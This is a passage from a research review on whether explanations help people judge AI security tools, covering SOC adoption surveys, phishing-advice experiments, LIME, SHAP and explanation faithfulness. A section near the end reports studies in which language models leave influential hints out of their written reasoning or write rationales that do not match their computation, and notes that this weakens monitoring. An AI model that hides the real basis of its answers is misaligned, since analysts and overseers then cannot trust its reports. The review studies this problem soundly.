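Recent surveys suggest that SOCs have been quick to adopt language models, which we might not expect if opacity drove people away. However, companies with something to sell produced two of the main surveys.

The security startup Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States, all at organisations with at least 200 employees. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 74% said they had deployed AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Strike48 benefits if buyers believe everyone else has already bought agents. Some of the increase may also come from differences in who answered each survey or what they counted as an agent.

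Only 30% of teams gave their agents high or full autonomy. Another 47% had people carry out the actions or approve them in advance, and 23% let agents act within set limits. When asked what they would need before trusting an agent to act alone, 57% chose proven accuracy in their own environment over time, and 53% chose a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it. A four-point gap in a sample of this size may well be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that leaders care more about accuracy than about audit trails.

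An audit trail shows what the agent did and which data it used, which isn't quite an explanation. A company might want the trail mainly to find out afterwards what went wrong. Both answers also concern whether an agent may act without supervision, and a leader who refuses to allow that may still be content to use the agent as an adviser. Strike48's co-founder, Tim Leehealy, blames the remaining distrust on poorly designed deployments and considers the models mature enough, but his company has a commercial interest in that view.

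Dropzone AI, which sells software that investigates alerts, found lower figures. According to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 39% of Dropzone's respondents used AI in full production, and a quarter worried that incorrect AI investigations or actions would affect security. Respondents also reported that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Dropzone's business depends on SOCs having more alerts than they can handle, so the 55% calls for some caution. If it is roughly right, though, much automated advice goes unused because nobody gets to it, and explanations can't help with alerts that nobody opens.

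*AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed* (Tarre, 2026) reports that ISSA, an association of security professionals, and the research firm Omdia found that 83% of organisations were using AI for cybersecurity or planning to. That figure could include many organisations that hadn't started using it.

The surveys also fit poorly with the rival explanation. In a survey described in ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools*, nine in ten respondents said that actions recommended by AI had led to incorrect outcomes. If errors alone were enough to make organisations give up a tool, adoption should have suffered.

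Companies may adopt opaque tools partly because the people who buy them aren't the ones who work with them. Thurner and colleagues' participants were strongly willing to adopt language models, but said that competition left them little choice. A company can deploy an agent under pressure from its rivals while its analysts ignore the agent's recommendations, and a survey of leaders would still count that as adoption. High deployment figures therefore show that opacity hasn't kept these tools out of SOCs, but not that analysts trust them.

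### Separating opacity from error

An experiment could separate the effect of opacity from the effect of mistakes by giving two groups of analysts the same detector and the same alerts, but showing only one group the reasons for the detector's verdicts. Both groups would then see the same mistakes. The analysts would have to be free to stop using the detector, and the experiment would have to run long enough for some of them to do so, because it would be testing the claim that people abandon opaque tools.

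None of the interviews, forum posts, query logs or surveys above makes this comparison. Banstola and colleagues come closest in a working SOC. Use of their tool rose after they added screenshots of its sources, but they had no control group and only three earlier cases for comparison.

Laboratory studies have tested parts of the premise that opaque tools lose trust and go unused. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, highlighting words gave the classifier some extra influence over participants, but they couldn't switch it off, and Berger and colleagues found no consistent effect of this kind. Dietvorst and colleagues let people stop using their model but didn't vary how much of its reasoning people could see. An experiment with security alerts that let people stop using the tool, and compared those who saw explanations with those who didn't, would test the premise fairly directly.

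Until someone runs that experiment, errors seem more likely than opacity to be the main cause of distrust. Practitioners complain about unreliable output in every period and every kind of study, false alarms are common for simple arithmetical reasons, and people in the laboratory lost confidence in a model after watching it fail. Workload probably explains much of the rest, particularly why some alerts go unopened. The evidence that opacity is a separate cause comes mostly from what small samples of practitioners have said, and analysts have kept using opaque language models.

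A weaker version of the premise is more plausible: people use a tool only for jobs where they can check its answers, and an unexplained verdict takes longer to check. If so, an explanation could increase a tool's use by saving analysts time, even if they learned nothing from it about how the tool works. It would do little for a tool if ten out of eleven of its alarms were still false.

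## How often people accept wrong security advice

The evidence partly supports the second premise, that people who use a security tool accept its wrong verdicts along with its right ones. In one experiment, people followed a chatbot's wrong security advice in about half of their tasks. In another, errors in advice about emails made people worse at spotting phishing. But acceptance varied widely with what people already knew, and none of the experiments gives a rate that would hold for an ordinary office, let alone a security operations center.

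### Wrong advice about emails

In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of advice on 489 paid participants recruited through Prolific. One group got generic tips about phishing, another got accurate advice tailored to each email, and the third got tailored advice with occasional errors. The researchers call this third kind realistic because software sometimes extracts an email's features incorrectly. Participants judged emails with and without guidance, and the researchers measured their accuracy and confidence.

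Tailored advice helped more than generic tips, but errors in it lowered people's accuracy. The second and third groups got the same kind of advice, so comparing them isolates the effect of the errors fairly well. In the summary *Phishing User Guidance* (2024), Saka writes that the errors "sometimes misled users" and warns that wrong advice can do more harm than good. The warning is plausible for a single email, but a tool that makes occasional errors may still help its users on balance.

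A small fall in overall accuracy can result from a lot of over-reliance. Suppose each person judges ten emails, the advice is wrong on two of them, and these errors reduce average accuracy from 80% to 74%. Each person then misjudges 0.6 more emails on average. If all of those mistakes are on the two emails with wrong advice, accuracy on those two has fallen by 30 percentage points. Some of the mistakes could instead come from people who notice an error in the advice and start to doubt good advice, which would be under-reliance.

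In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection* (Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2025), 295 people in the United States judged two spam emails and two legitimate ones. For 140 of them, the mock inbox included a chatbot, which the researchers asked them to use. It ran on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers had tested the emails on the model beforehand and chosen two that it labelled correctly and two that it got wrong.

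| Email | Model's earlier label | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot | Agreed with chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Netflix message | Right | 96.4% | 96.5% | 82.1% |
| Genuine Amazon message | Wrong | 28.2% | 19.4% | 86.4% |
| Genuine personal message | Right | 58.5% | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Work-from-home spam | Wrong | 95.5% | 96.8% | 88.6% |

Overall, people were right 72.5% of the time without the chatbot and 70.8% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They agreed with the chatbot slightly more often on the two emails the model had mislabelled, which looks like over-reliance.

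The results for the work-from-home spam cast doubt on this. Nearly 97% of people with the chatbot recognised the email as spam and nearly 89% agreed with the chatbot's answers, so at least 85% did both. That would be very unlikely if the chatbot had labelled the email legitimate. It probably gave participants a different answer than it gave the researchers, so their agreement on this email isn't evidence of over-reliance. The scoring was also lenient, since participants could choose several labels and Morales Flores and colleagues counted a response as correct if any label was right.

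The Amazon email is a more convincing case. It was genuine but looked suspicious because it asked the recipient to reply with the type of card and its last two digits, and 72% of people without the chatbot got it wrong. If the chatbot called it spam, most of those who agreed would have made the same mistake alone. Berger and colleagues' method for estimating reliance from a control group can correct for this. With the chatbot, 19.4% of people recognised the email as genuine, compared with 28.2% without it. That is 31% lower, which suggests that about three in ten of the people who would have been right alone accepted the wrong answer. But the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the estimate assumes that the chatbot gave everyone the wrong answer.

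The chatbot also seems to have changed what people looked at, or at least what they mentioned. When explaining their decision about the fake Netflix message, 90% of people without the chatbot cited the sender's address and 76% cited the link, compared with 45% and 32% of people with it. People with the chatbot more often cited the wording and the request for personal information. Both groups were right about 96% of the time, so the change did no harm here. It could matter with a better-written fake, where the address and the link may be the only signs that it is fake.

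Morales Flores and colleagues believe that participants were letting the chatbot think for them. All but two of the 140 asked it to classify the emails, but the researchers had told them to use it for that, and at least one was checking an opinion they had already formed. We can't tell how many would have asked without the instruction.

People also accept false warnings about genuine mail. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants role-played reading email and chose how to react to each message. Security warnings made them less likely to choose to click on phishing links, and false alerts also reduced clicks. The paper describes this effect as harmless in the short run and presents a greater concern, that people who see constant false alerts will start to ignore them. But avoiding a genuine invoice or bank message may also cause harm. Participants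 had nothing to lose by not clicking, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily people obey false warnings at work.

### Following advice without trusting it

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) gave 15 people the more open-ended job of setting up a work-from-home computer with help from what they believed was a new security chatbot. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and the automatic screen lock. For the last two tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a manipulated version of the chatbot. They varied the task order so that each topic sometimes came with bad advice. Participants made the changes on a working Windows system, so the researchers could compare what most of them did with what they said.

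People used the wrong advice to complete 16 of the 30 manipulated tasks (53%). The paper also says that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would come to 20 tasks (67%). Even the lower figure is imprecise because so few people took part. If all 30 tasks were independent, it would be consistent with a true rate of about 36% to 70%, and the uncertainty is greater because each person did two of them.

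Participants caught some errors much more often than others. Only one of six trusted the advice to switch off the screen lock or set a very long delay, because people could see the danger of leaving a work computer unlocked. Four of six trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once. The chatbot's explanation was that one program might catch what another had missed, which sounded sensible to people who didn't know that they should run only one at a time. Participants disagreed about the advice to use a short password, perhaps because the chatbot described long ones as out of date.

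Distrust didn't always stop people from following advice. Participants trusted the normal chatbot in 34 of the 42 classified tasks, but the manipulated one in only 11 of 28, so many of them sensed that something was wrong. Yet four people with very low trust in the manipulated chatbot still did what it recommended. One of them had no experience with firewalls and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance. The gap may have been wider than it appears here, because the researchers partly used people's actions to decide whether a neutral trust rating counted as trust.

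Correct directions to a setting made bad advice about it easier to believe. The manipulated chatbot generally still gave accurate directions, and Lit and colleagues noticed that trust rose when the directions worked. One participant refused to turn off the screen lock but rated the chatbot higher than on the previous task, apparently because it had shown him where to find the setting. People could check the directions immediately by looking at the screen, but had no similar way to check whether the change was wise.

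The 53% may overstate how often people would follow such advice elsewhere. The researchers told participants to complete the tasks based on the chatbot's advice, watched them work, and gave them no internet connection for looking anything up. The study also had no group working without a chatbot, and some people choose short passwords containing a pet's name without any encouragement. However, Lit and colleagues point out that a new employee told to use the company's chatbot would face similar pressure to follow its advice.

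### Language models and harder decisions

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave a set of security tasks to 21 master's students with some background in security. Eleven worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. Using a model made the biggest difference on a genuine email, which 18% of the unaided students and 88% of the aided ones correctly judged not to be phishing. Results were less consistent on hard questions about matching defences to threats. Students with a language model often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against threats it does little to stop.

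Pekaric and colleagues warn that fluent answers can lead people to accept errors. This may have happened on the hard questions, but the researchers didn't plant any errors, so they can't say how often students accepted wrong advice. A student who picked the wrong defence could have followed the model's answer or ignored it.

Pekaric and colleagues also compared students by resilience, using a questionnaire of six statements about how well a person recovers from stress. Resilience correlated strongly with performance among students who could use a language model (0.864) and less strongly among the others (0.491). They suggest that resilient people can evaluate a model's advice critically, while less resilient people risk relying on it too much.

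Data from ten people is weak evidence for this conclusion. Questionnaire scores could range from 6 to 30, but the aided group's scores had a standard deviation of just 0.88, so the "high-resilience" students probably scored only a point or two above the rest. With groups this small, the difference between the two correlations could also easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14 on a standard test). The questionnaire measures how people cope with stress, not what they know about security, so the result doesn't show that experts rely on language models more sensibly than novices.

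### What these samples leave out

None of these experiments studied working SOC analysts. Lit and colleagues excluded security professionals because they wanted participants without expert knowledge. Analysts would probably catch more bad advice about passwords and firewalls, but their tools also make mistakes on questions that analysts themselves find hard.

A small study can show that something happens, such as people following advice they distrust, but not how common it is. Larger online samples give more precise figures, but their participants usually know they are judging emails for a study and lose nothing if they get one wrong. Participants may also be unusually familiar with the technology. In the spam experiment, 96% of the chatbot group had used ChatGPT before. A single session also can't show how months of mostly good advice affect a person's willingness to question it.

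### When accepting a wrong verdict is reasonable

As Guo and colleagues argue, accepting a wrong verdict can be the best choice given what a person knows. How much contrary evidence a novice needs before overruling a filter depends on the filter's accuracy. If it is right 95% of the time, the odds that it is right about a typical email are 19 to 1. Suppose that it flags an invoice and she notices a detail that is ten times as common when the filter is wrong as when it is right, perhaps an order number that matches her records. Then

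odds that the verdict is right = odds before ÷ strength of the contrary evidence

The odds are now 1.9 to 1, so the filter is still more likely to be right than wrong. The same evidence leads to different conclusions with different filters.

| Filter's accuracy | Odds before | Odds after | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
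| 99% | 99 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she should overrule the 80% filter and trust the other two. So the over-reliance rate can rise as a tool improves without anyone becoming careless, although people may still accept fewer mistakes in total because the tool makes fewer. The right choice also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If an alert labelled "benign" has a 91% chance of being harmless, an analyst should still investigate it when missing an attack would be more than about ten times as bad as a wasted investigation.

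Ignoring strong evidence in plain view is a different failure. Students in Skitka's study did this when they followed the monitoring aid instead of gauges and a map they knew never failed. In Lit's study, one person switched off the screen lock on a computer that might hold customers' names and addresses, though he probably knew enough to see the risk.

The people who followed the bad firewall advice are easier to defend. They didn't know what a correct setting looked like, so telling them to be more careful wouldn't have helped much. They also had no one else to ask, and had already completed three tasks with a chatbot that mostly gave good advice.

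### What makes over-reliance more likely

Lack of knowledge is the best-supported cause of accepting wrong advice. People can catch some errors with little knowledge. They don't have to understand how a screen lock works to see why a work computer should have one. But a little knowledge can also make bad advice more convincing. The antivirus advice was persuasive because it relied on the often sound idea that several layers of protection are better than one.

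People also have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants rated their confidence in each judgement about an email from 0 to 100. On average, they were more confident when they were right, for both phishing and legitimate emails. People who defer to a tool mainly when they feel unsure might therefore do better than people who always defer, although the difference in average confidence doesn't rule out many confident mistakes.

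Time pressure should make over-reliance worse because it weakens people's own judgement. Morales Flores and colleagues cite a study in which people's accuracy at detecting spam fell to nearly 50% when their time was limited. People who are almost guessing have good reason to follow even a mediocre tool, and they have less chance to notice evidence against it. This evidence is indirect, though, because none of the experiments above that tested wrong advice varied how much time people had. In the spam experiment, participants got five minutes per email, far more than most people spend on one at work.

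Rare errors are probably harder to catch than common ones. Morales Flores and colleagues cite earlier work on spam in which people over-relied on highly accurate models and agreed with their mistakes. The manipulated chatbot gave bad advice in two of five tasks, which may be often enough to make people suspect the tool, as several of Lit's participants did. Someone who sees one error in a thousand verdicts gets little practice at spotting them.

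A detector's alarms can be mostly false even if it rarely passes an attack as harmless. In the earlier example of 10,000 events, about ten in eleven alarms were false, which gives analysts good reason to doubt them. But the detector also passed about 9,890 events as harmless, and on average only 0.1 of these, or about one in 99,000, belonged to an attack. An analyst could therefore learn to dismiss the alarms and never question the events the detector passes, which would be under-reliance on its alarms and over-reliance on its "harmless" verdicts.

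The same thing can happen with email if people take the absence of a warning to mean that a message is safe, although it usually is. Suppose an employee is sent 10,000 emails, 100 of them phishing, and the filter stops 99 of those without blocking any genuine mail. Only one of the 9,901 emails that reach her is phishing. Saka and colleagues note that phishing emails that get past filters are usually sophisticated, so this one would probably be hard to recognise.

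Experiments on phishing may miss over-reliance on filters because participants know they are supposed to judge each email. Mossano and Volkamer, who reviewed research on people's misconceptions about phishing, point out that someone who did well in a study might not examine emails at all at home, trusting the filter to block every attack. They offer this as a possibility, but *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) found that some people believe antivirus software can protect them from phishing. Such beliefs could lead people to respond unsafely even when they know how to recognise a phishing email or have already noticed something suspicious in it.

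## What an explanation of a security verdict contains

Some explanations of a phishing warning describe how the filter reached its verdict, while others describe the email itself.

### One email explained five ways

Suppose an office worker gets an email about an overdue invoice. The link text shows her supplier's web address, but the link leads to a different site, whose domain is three days old. The email tells her to pay today. The sender is in her contacts. Suppose also that her email filter gives points for each of these features and adds them up.

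| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score for any email | −2.0 |
| Link text differs from destination | +1.8 |
| Domain is three days old | +1.5 |
| Urgent wording | +0.6 |
| Sender is in contacts | −0.9 |
| Total | 1.0 |

The points are log-odds, which convert to a probability like this:

probability of phishing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 means a probability of 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This email's total of 1.0 gives a probability of about 73%. The filter flags every email above 50%, so it flags this one.

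A feature-based explanation lists the properties that affected the verdict, and may include the points for each. The full list would show the recipient that the link counted most and that having the sender in her contacts counted against the verdict. A warning may show much less. Each feature-based warning explained only one feature, such as a fake Amazon address ending in ".com.cz", in an experiment by Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*

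A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the verdict to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender turned her down on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but several such changes may exist, and Wachter and colleagues think it is often more helpful to give more than one. For the invoice email, either of two changes would have reversed the verdict on its own.

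| Change to the email | Total | Probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73% | Yes |
| Link text matches destination | −0.8 | 31% | No |
| Domain is long established | −0.5 | 38% | No |
| Wording is not urgent | 0.4 | 60% | Yes |
| Sender is not in contacts | 1.9 | 87% | Yes |

Counterfactuals describe the filter, and Wachter and colleagues note that they need not reflect reality. The filter would have passed the email if the link text had matched the destination, but the email could still have been a scam with an accurately labelled link. A warning can easily blur this distinction. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the counterfactual warnings in Cau and colleagues' study, and some used the phrase "The email would have been safe if…", which makes a doubtful claim about the email rather than the filter.

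A confidence score for this email would read "73% likely to be phishing". If the filter is well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 emails with that score are phishing. Otherwise, the score may only roughly rank emails by how likely they are to be phishing. Even a well-calibrated score gives the recipient nothing to check against the email, because many different combinations of features could produce the same 73%.

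Synthesised reasoning is a prose argument for the verdict. A language model might write that the link shows the supplier's address but leads to a site only three days old, and that demanding payment the same day is a common pressure tactic. This reads as if someone had weighed the evidence, whether the model reached the verdict itself or was given the filter's verdict and told to explain it. Cau and colleagues gave their models an email and one suspicious feature, and asked them to explain that feature.

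Finally, the warning could include raw evidence, such as the record of the domain's registration date. This record doesn't depend on the filter, and the recipient or a colleague can look it up. It doesn't settle whether the verdict is right, since a supplier that has just changed its web address would also have a new domain.

### When the filter is not a simple sum

Many detectors don't reach a verdict by adding up points, so there is no list of points to show. Two widely used methods estimate such a list by varying the input and observing how the output changes.

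*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one verdict at a time. LIME makes thousands of copies of an email, deletes words from them at random, and gets the detector's score for each copy. It then assigns points to a handful of words so that the points for the words left in a copy add up to roughly that copy's score, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The result describes the detector's behaviour on similar emails and may be wrong for others. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features per case, it recovered more than 90% of those features.

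But LIME can only give reasons in terms of the features it varies. If it varies words, it can't report that the domain is three days old. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the explanations are uncertain, partly because they depend on a random sample of altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if the detector behaves in a complicated way even for very similar emails, there may be no simple sum that describes it well.

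*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the score among the features. SHAP adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results to get each feature's contribution. Four features can come in 24 orders, and the number grows so fast that SHAP usually estimates the averages from a sample. The contributions always add up to the difference between this email's score and the average score.

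Because SHAP compares an email with the average one, its numbers can differ from the filter's own points. If the filter simply adds up points and its features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its points multiplied by the difference between its value in this email and its average value. If 10% of emails had mismatched links, a mismatch worth 1.8 points in the filter would have a SHAP value of 1.62 (1.8 × 0.9). If half of them did, the value would fall to 0.9, although the filter's rule hadn't changed.

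Even accurate contributions can mislead someone who treats them as counterfactuals. Suppose the filter adds 3.3 points if an email has a mismatched link, a new domain or both. The invoice email, which has both, still scores 1.0. If the two features are added one at a time to an email that has neither, the first gets all 3.3 points and the second gets none, so averaging over both orders credits each with 1.65. A recipient who learns that the link mismatch is innocent might subtract 1.65 and expect the probability to fall to 34%. It would stay at 73%, because the new domain alone adds 3.3 points.

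Contributions also leave the reader to work out what the features mean. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what eight methods, including LIME and SHAP, would give for one line of a server log, a failed login as "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. The methods pick out some mixture of the username, the failed password and the address. That address is in a range reserved for private networks, so the attempt probably came from inside the organisation. An analyst would want to know whose machine it was, but none of the eight illustrations includes that.

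### Faithful, plausible, correct and verifiable

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that people often confuse. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its verdict, while a plausible one is convincing to people. For security advice, it also matters whether an explanation is correct and verifiable. It is correct if its claims about the email, the domain or the alert are true, and verifiable if the reader can check those claims without redoing the whole investigation.

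An explanation can faithfully describe a bad rule. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu under which a faithful explanation need not give good grounds for an answer, since the model may not have had any. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94% right on posts it hadn't seen. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new set of atheist and Christian websites, the classifier got only 57.3% right.

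A phishing filter could easily learn a rule like this. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) trained several filters on genuine emails from employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and phishing emails from 2015 to 2024. The best filter classified 98.55% of the validation emails correctly. A filter could do that well by recognising old office emails, and a faithful explanation would be a good way to find out whether it had.

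People can't identify which verdicts are wrong just by finding a bad rule, though. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained another classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and showed 27 graduate students ten of its verdicts. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw explanations, and only three did afterwards. They were right to lose trust in it, but eight of the ten verdicts were correct, so a student who rejected every verdict based on snow would have rejected mostly correct ones.

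An explanation can also be plausible, correct and verifiable without being faithful. Suppose the filter flagged the invoice email because the sending server was on a blocklist, and a language model then wrote the paragraph about the link and the new domain. Everything in the paragraph is true, and the recipient can check it, but none of it contributed to the verdict.

Language models can write this kind of rationale for wrong verdicts too. Cau and colleagues needed explanations for a simulated false alarm, a warning they forced to appear for a genuine email. They rejected two models, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because they couldn't get either to explain why the email was suspicious. This made sense for their experiment, but a filter's users might have benefited from knowing that a model couldn't produce a reason for the verdict.

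Some generated explanations are false. For the fake Amazon address, another rejected model produced the claim that ".com" is "typically found in other types of companies". Anyone who knows how web addresses work can dismiss this, but someone who doesn't might find it as convincing as the real reason, the extra ".cz".

Finally, readers may be unable to verify an explanation even when it is faithful and correct. If a filter flags an email because the vendor's private records link the sending server to earlier attacks, the recipient can't check those records and has to trust the vendor.

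### How to test for faithfulness

Asking people whether an explanation seems right doesn't test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because they would already need to know how the model works. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its verdict is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its verdicts.

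A more direct test is to delete the features an explanation names and see whether the verdict changes. In the original invoice example, removing the link mismatch reverses the verdict but removing the urgent wording doesn't, so an explanation that named only the wording would do badly. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such tests for some inputs, because explanations simplify what they describe. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model or kind of case, and whether that is faithful enough for the purpose.

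Kuikel and colleagues applied a related test to three language models judging 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails. They masked words in each email to measure how much each word influenced the verdict and how much it influenced the model's written explanation. They then scored how closely the two patterns matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Model | Match on phishing emails | Phishing emails caught | Genuine emails recognised |
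|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.97 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 8B | 0.95 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The two models with the best-matched explanations missed most of the phishing. Llama 7B judged a fake Chase Bank survey genuine, partly because the sender's name was Chase Bank, although anyone can type that name. Its score for that email was 0.99. The explanation may well have reflected the poor reasoning behind the wrong verdict.

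These results show that a good faithfulness score doesn't mean the verdict is right. They come from only three small models and 40 emails, which is too little to show that faithful models are generally worse at catching phishing. The score also measures only whether the same words had influence, so a model could score well while misdescribing how it used them.

Some evidence suggests that plausible explanations are more likely to be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness, but warns that its sample was small. GPT-4o, a language model, rated plausibility, so the result may not apply to what people find convincing.

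### Whether written reasoning reports what a model did

Checking a language model's account of its own verdict is harder, because the process behind the verdict may be too complex to establish. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem. Researchers add a cue to a question, such as a suggested answer, and look for cases where it changes the model's answer. If the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the cue in those cases, it has left out something that affected the answer.

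Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues regularly influenced models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* later used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer. According to Young, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a more detailed rationale isn't necessarily more faithful.

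Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the training method and model family predicted them better than size did. The rates also varied with the kind of hint, and were 53.9% for hints that exploited the models' tendency to agree with the user. Part of the variation may come from the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

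A user's chance of seeing the hint acknowledged depends heavily on which part of the output they read. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The gap could also arise because final answers leave out much of the working, regardless of its content. In either case, an analyst who sees only a short rationale beside an alert could miss an influence that the full working would reveal.

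*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model wrote a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The reasoning didn't match the computation that had produced the answer, and readers couldn't have detected the mismatch from the text alone.

The problem persists in more recent models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that written reasoning is less useful for monitoring GPT-6 Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

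None of these hint experiments used security alerts, and planted hints may not reflect ordinary use. But an alert can include something very like a hint, such as a "benign" label from another tool. A language model might call the alert benign because of that label, yet write a rationale that mentions only a harmless-looking command. The analyst may then think that two tools reached the same verdict independently, when the second largely copied the first.

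### What unfaithfulness means for a reader who can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that someone deciding a single case needs an explanation that helps them verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant to them. If the recipient of the invoice email confirms that the domain is three days old, this counts against the email whether or not the filter used it. The hint experiments don't change that, because they show that models leave out influences on their answers, and everything the models do write could still be true.

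However, a reader who confirms every fact in an explanation has not necessarily verified the verdict, because an unfaithful rationale may leave out evidence against it. The paragraph about the invoice could mention the link, the new domain and the urgent wording but omit that the sender is in her contacts. Every claim in it would be true, but the filter's points would give a probability of 87% on those three facts, compared with 73% on all four. A one-sided rationale for closing a real alert as benign could do more damage, because the analyst might never look for the missing evidence.

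Faithfulness also matters when someone wants to overrule the tool. In the earlier case, the recipient knows that her supplier uses an outside billing firm, which would explain the link mismatch cited in the warning. If the warning faithfully reports the original filter's points, she can disregard the 1.8 points for the mismatch, which lowers the probability to 31%. But if the filter actually flagged the email because the sending server was on a blocklist, she has refuted a reason it never used, and she might pay a criminal. She could avoid this problem by phoning the supplier on a number she already has and asking about the invoice, because that would check the verdict itself.

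Unfaithful explanations are a harder problem to avoid for someone who maintains the filter. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for fixing a model or predicting how it will handle new cases. If an explanation wrongly attributes false alarms to mismatched links, an administrator who exempts the billing firm's links in response could leave the false alarms in place and make it easier for attackers who imitate the firm to get through.

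## Explanations in phishing warnings for ordinary users

The third premise is that people who can see the reasons for a verdict accept the right verdicts and reject the wrong ones. Most experiments on explained phishing warnings can't test this, because every warning in them was correct. The few that included a wrong verdict give the premise little support.

Explanations in phishing warnings can persuade people to accept more verdicts, right or wrong. They can also teach people to recognise phishing themselves, which researchers can test by removing the warnings. The claim that explanations reduce over-reliance concerns a different effect, calibration, in which people accept right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. Any of these effects could reduce clicks on phishing links.

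### Warnings with and without reasons

Greco and colleagues (2025) compared generic phishing warnings with warnings that also gave manually written, feature-based explanations. According to Cau and colleagues, who later reused the study's emails and warning design, people clicked through to the suspicious site on 20.8% of the generic warnings and 11.8% of the warnings with explanations.

This is good evidence that explanations can make a correct warning more effective. But the figures cover only phishing links, so they don't show whether the explanations also made people more likely to obey false alarms.

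Greco's warnings were also hard to overlook. *APOLLO* (2024), which presents a GPT-based tool that detects phishing emails and writes explanations for users, distinguishes active warnings, which interrupt the user, from passive ones such as banners. Active warnings work better, but only web browsers use them today. Some of the evidence for explanations doesn't separate their effect from that of interruption. Cau and colleagues cite an experiment by Buono and colleagues in which active warnings with explanations did much better than passive warnings without them, but the interruption alone might account for the difference.

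Extra detail seems to matter less when the warning is a banner above the email. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a large, long-running field study in which participants received simulated phishing emails. Those who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw short warnings and 1,289 for those who saw detailed ones. Short warnings provided nearly all of the benefit, and the paper concludes that detailed ones don't seem to protect people better.

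### An experiment with a false alarm

Cau and colleagues came closer to testing the premise, because one of their warnings was wrong. They compared five groups of 150 people. One group had seen Greco's human-written explanations. The other four each saw explanations written by a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B) in either a feature-based or a counterfactual style.

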